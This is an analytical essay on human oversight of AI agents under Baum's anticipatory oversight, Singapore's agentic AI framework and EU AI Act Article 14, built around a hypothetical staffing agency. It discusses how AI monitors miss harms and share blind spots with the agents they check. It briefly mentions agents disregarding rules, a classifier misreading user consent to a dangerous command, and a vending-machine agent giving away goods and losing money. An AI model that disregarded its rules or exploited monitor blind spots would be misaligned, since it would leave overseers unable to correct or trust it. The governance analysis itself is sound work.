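Baum and Laux's third kind of involvement, in which a person sets limits before the system acts, avoids the problem of speed. Baum and colleagues develop it into "anticipatory oversight". The person in charge, whom they call the principal, writes a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions, which specify when the agent must hand over to a person. After the agent has acted within this agenda, the principal inspects what it did, including the reasons it recorded, and revises the agenda for next time.

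This structure comes partly from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of automated machinery into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. When an agent acts quickly and on its own, monitoring is the part people can do least well, so they are more useful planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

A manager who delegates to an employee does much the same, but Baum and colleagues think the manager has advantages that an agent's principal lacks. The employee has learned the norms of a profession, and the manager can check that he understands why something matters and correct him if he doesn't. A principal cannot rely on such a conversation to change how an agent behaves, so she has to write down reasons that an employee would take for granted.

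The remote reasons most need to be written down. Baum and colleagues describe a self-driving car that brakes and gives way correctly at every moment but ignores the driver's plan to arrive home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the staffing agency's agents might send a thousand polite and accurate rejections and defeat the agency's aim of giving career changers a fair chance, even though no single letter would look wrong to a reviewer or a monitor.

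Some evidence suggests that people review plans more carefully than single steps. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans but only 3 per cent of its requests to run individual commands. They may have rejected many plans because they disliked the approach rather than because they saw a danger, but they were evidently reading them.

Baum and colleagues divide failures of anticipatory oversight into failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. At the staffing agency, a specification failure might be the manager forgetting to forbid the agent to send medical documents. In a translation failure, she might write the rule but a technician might set the permissions wrongly. In a compliance failure, the agent might disregard the rule, and in an inspection failure, nobody might read the logs that show it doing so. Each failure traces to a different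 person or company, and an AI monitor mainly helps with compliance failures. Baum and colleagues accept that an agenda cannot replace intervention while the agent is running. In their account, the escalation conditions determine when a person steps in.

### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore launched official guidance on AI agents on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes the guidance as the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for businesses. It consists of recommendations to organisations that use agents, whether they build or buy them.

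Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which wrote the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, thinks human approval has to change because automation bias is a bigger concern with more capable agents. It recommends defining checkpoints at which a person must approve, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly auditing human oversight to check that it still works. According to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*, automated monitoring should complement these measures. Organisations and people remain accountable for what the agents do. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a law firm's summary, adds that human involvement should scale with the complexity of the task.

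The advice to audit the approvers goes further than the EU AI Act. The staffing agency could follow it by staging errors, as Anthropic's vendor did. The agency might occasionally insert a request to send a medical file to the wrong employer and record how many reviewers refuse it.

The checkpoints would also limit the agency's dependence on its monitor. If every message with a medical document attached needs a person's approval, the reviewer will see the wrongly addressed certificate even when the monitor finds nothing wrong with it. A simple rule about attachments can pick out these messages, so no AI system has to judge them first. If 200 of the 50,000 daily actions fell into such categories, reviewing them at three minutes each would take ten hours a day, which the agency could manage. But a checkpoint catches only the kinds of action listed beforehand.

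### Whether a monitor and an accountable person are enough for Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight only of high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. A coding agent that writes ordinary software would normally fall outside Article 14. The staffing agency's agents fall within it because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use.

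The agency might argue as follows:

1. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the agents, but it does not require them to watch every action.
2. A monitor detects harmful actions among thousands of harmless ones better than people do.
3. An employee who receives the monitor's alerts and can stop the agents is therefore able to oversee them.
4. The employee and the agency remain accountable for the result.

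On this view, the monitor observes the agents and does most of the appraisal, while people keep the power to intervene and remain accountable.

**People need not watch every action.** This fits the most convincing reading of Article 14, under which people must be able to monitor and override a system. On Futurium, an online forum run by the European Commission where users speak only for themselves, practitioners have debated what the article means for agents. In *Article 14 at runtime*, Sirkkavaara (2026) argues that oversight of agents has to work action by action, because a sequence of actions can cause harm even if each one passed a test beforehand. He wants a system that permits or refuses each consequential action, or refers it to a person, and that records the reason and states how uncertain its risk estimate is. A risk score of 0.4 deserves more caution if the true value could be anywhere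 from 0.15 to 0.85 than if it lies between 0.35 and 0.45.

Sirkkavaara compares this to a bank that scores every transaction and has staff check a small fraction. His proposal therefore doesn't require constant human attention and is compatible with the agency's argument. He also promotes his own open-source software for this purpose, so he has an interest in the Act being read this way.

*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026) started a second Futurium discussion. In it, Remy Wehrung suggested that Article 14 may not require a human to perform every oversight activity, and that AI systems could continuously check that human oversight remained available and effective. Mototsugu Shiraki replied that a monitor can verify that a person took a step but cannot supply the person's reasons if nobody recorded them. Both points are correct. A monitor could confirm that the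 agency's employee opened a flagged message and clicked "release" after twelve seconds, but it could not determine why she thought the message was safe unless she had recorded her reasons.

The figures support the claim that a monitor detects harm better than people do for obvious dangers, but much less for ambiguous ones. A monitor may also share the blind spots of the agent it checks. Anthropic's classifier, for example, runs on a Claude model and checks agents that also run on Claude. When the classifier wrongly concluded that a user had agreed to a dangerous command, the agent had presumably misread the user in the same way.

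A second monitor adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, and the same is true of the second person who verifies a biometric match. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Better tools, including a second AI agent acting as "CEO", improved the results in Anthropic's own offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system ordered live fish, gave away a games console and lost more than $1,000.

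The agency could fairly defend using the monitor by pointing out that human reviewers also share blind spots, and that nearly all of Anthropic's testers approved the same kind of command. This does not justify relying on the monitor alone. The agency can reduce the problem of shared blind spots by choosing a monitor from a different supplier and using information that neither system produced, such as complaints from applicants.

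The weakest step in the argument is the claim that an employee who receives alerts can oversee the agents. One difficulty is that Article 26 requires her to have the authority to do the job, so she has to be able to stop an agent as well as clear its alerts. She also needs some say over how the monitor works. If her manager can cut the flags from 500 a day to 50 to save time, the manager has more control over the agents than she does.

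Sirkkavaara describes an agent that is allowed to read, export and delete data, where each permission seems harmless but the combination does not. Wehrung objected that the more fundamental question is why anyone granted all three together. He wants deployers to justify every power they delegate as well as observe every action. An employee who can only respond to alerts cannot revoke a permission the agent should never have had.

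According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Singapore framework recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent or user. If the supervisor is another agent, the agency would still have to be able to trace the chain of supervision to a person, because Article 26 requires it to assign oversight to natural persons.

The other difficulty is that the employee sees only what the monitor flags, which is sometimes deliberate. OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its own staff use, and IT Brief UK reports that people there see only the interactions that appear problematic, which OpenAI says limits wider human review of its employees' work. The staffing agency could give the same reason for keeping applicants' correspondence from its reviewers. But under Article 14, overseers should be able to detect unexpected performance. An employee who sees only flagged interactions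 cannot do this, and in the invented example she would never learn of the fifth harmful action.

A list of checkpoints would show the human overseer some of what the monitor misses, and random checks would show her a little more. If she reviewed 500 unflagged actions every day for a year, she would find about four of the 365 harmful actions the monitor missed, which would probably be enough to reveal a recurring fault. With both additions and the power to stop the agents, she can plausibly oversee their work, whereas alerts alone would limit her to the part the monitor can already assess.

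**Someone remains accountable.** The monitor cannot be held accountable, and different companies may have developed the model, the agent and the monitor. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem and argue that requiring providers to disclose information does not solve it. They also find that agents widen the gap between what the different companies know. A deployer such as the staffing agency may be unable to tell whether a harmful action came from the model, the agent's design or the instructions the agency gave the agent.

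Under the AI Act, the agency keeps its own duties as deployer, whatever its suppliers did. A contract does not relieve it of those duties, although it may let the agency recover some of its losses.

It is harder to decide whom the agency should hold responsible internally. The employee on duty did nothing wrong when the fifth action went through, because nobody showed it to her. Baum and colleagues propose "strict moral answerability", under which the principal owes an explanation for what the agent did, even without being at fault, because the principal could have taken precautions beforehand. This is a moral claim and does not create legal liability, but it supports making the manager answerable. The manager chose the monitor, accepted its miss rate and let the agents send medical documents, and can explain and change those choices. The agency should therefore assign oversight to that manager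 as well as to the employee who reviews the flags.
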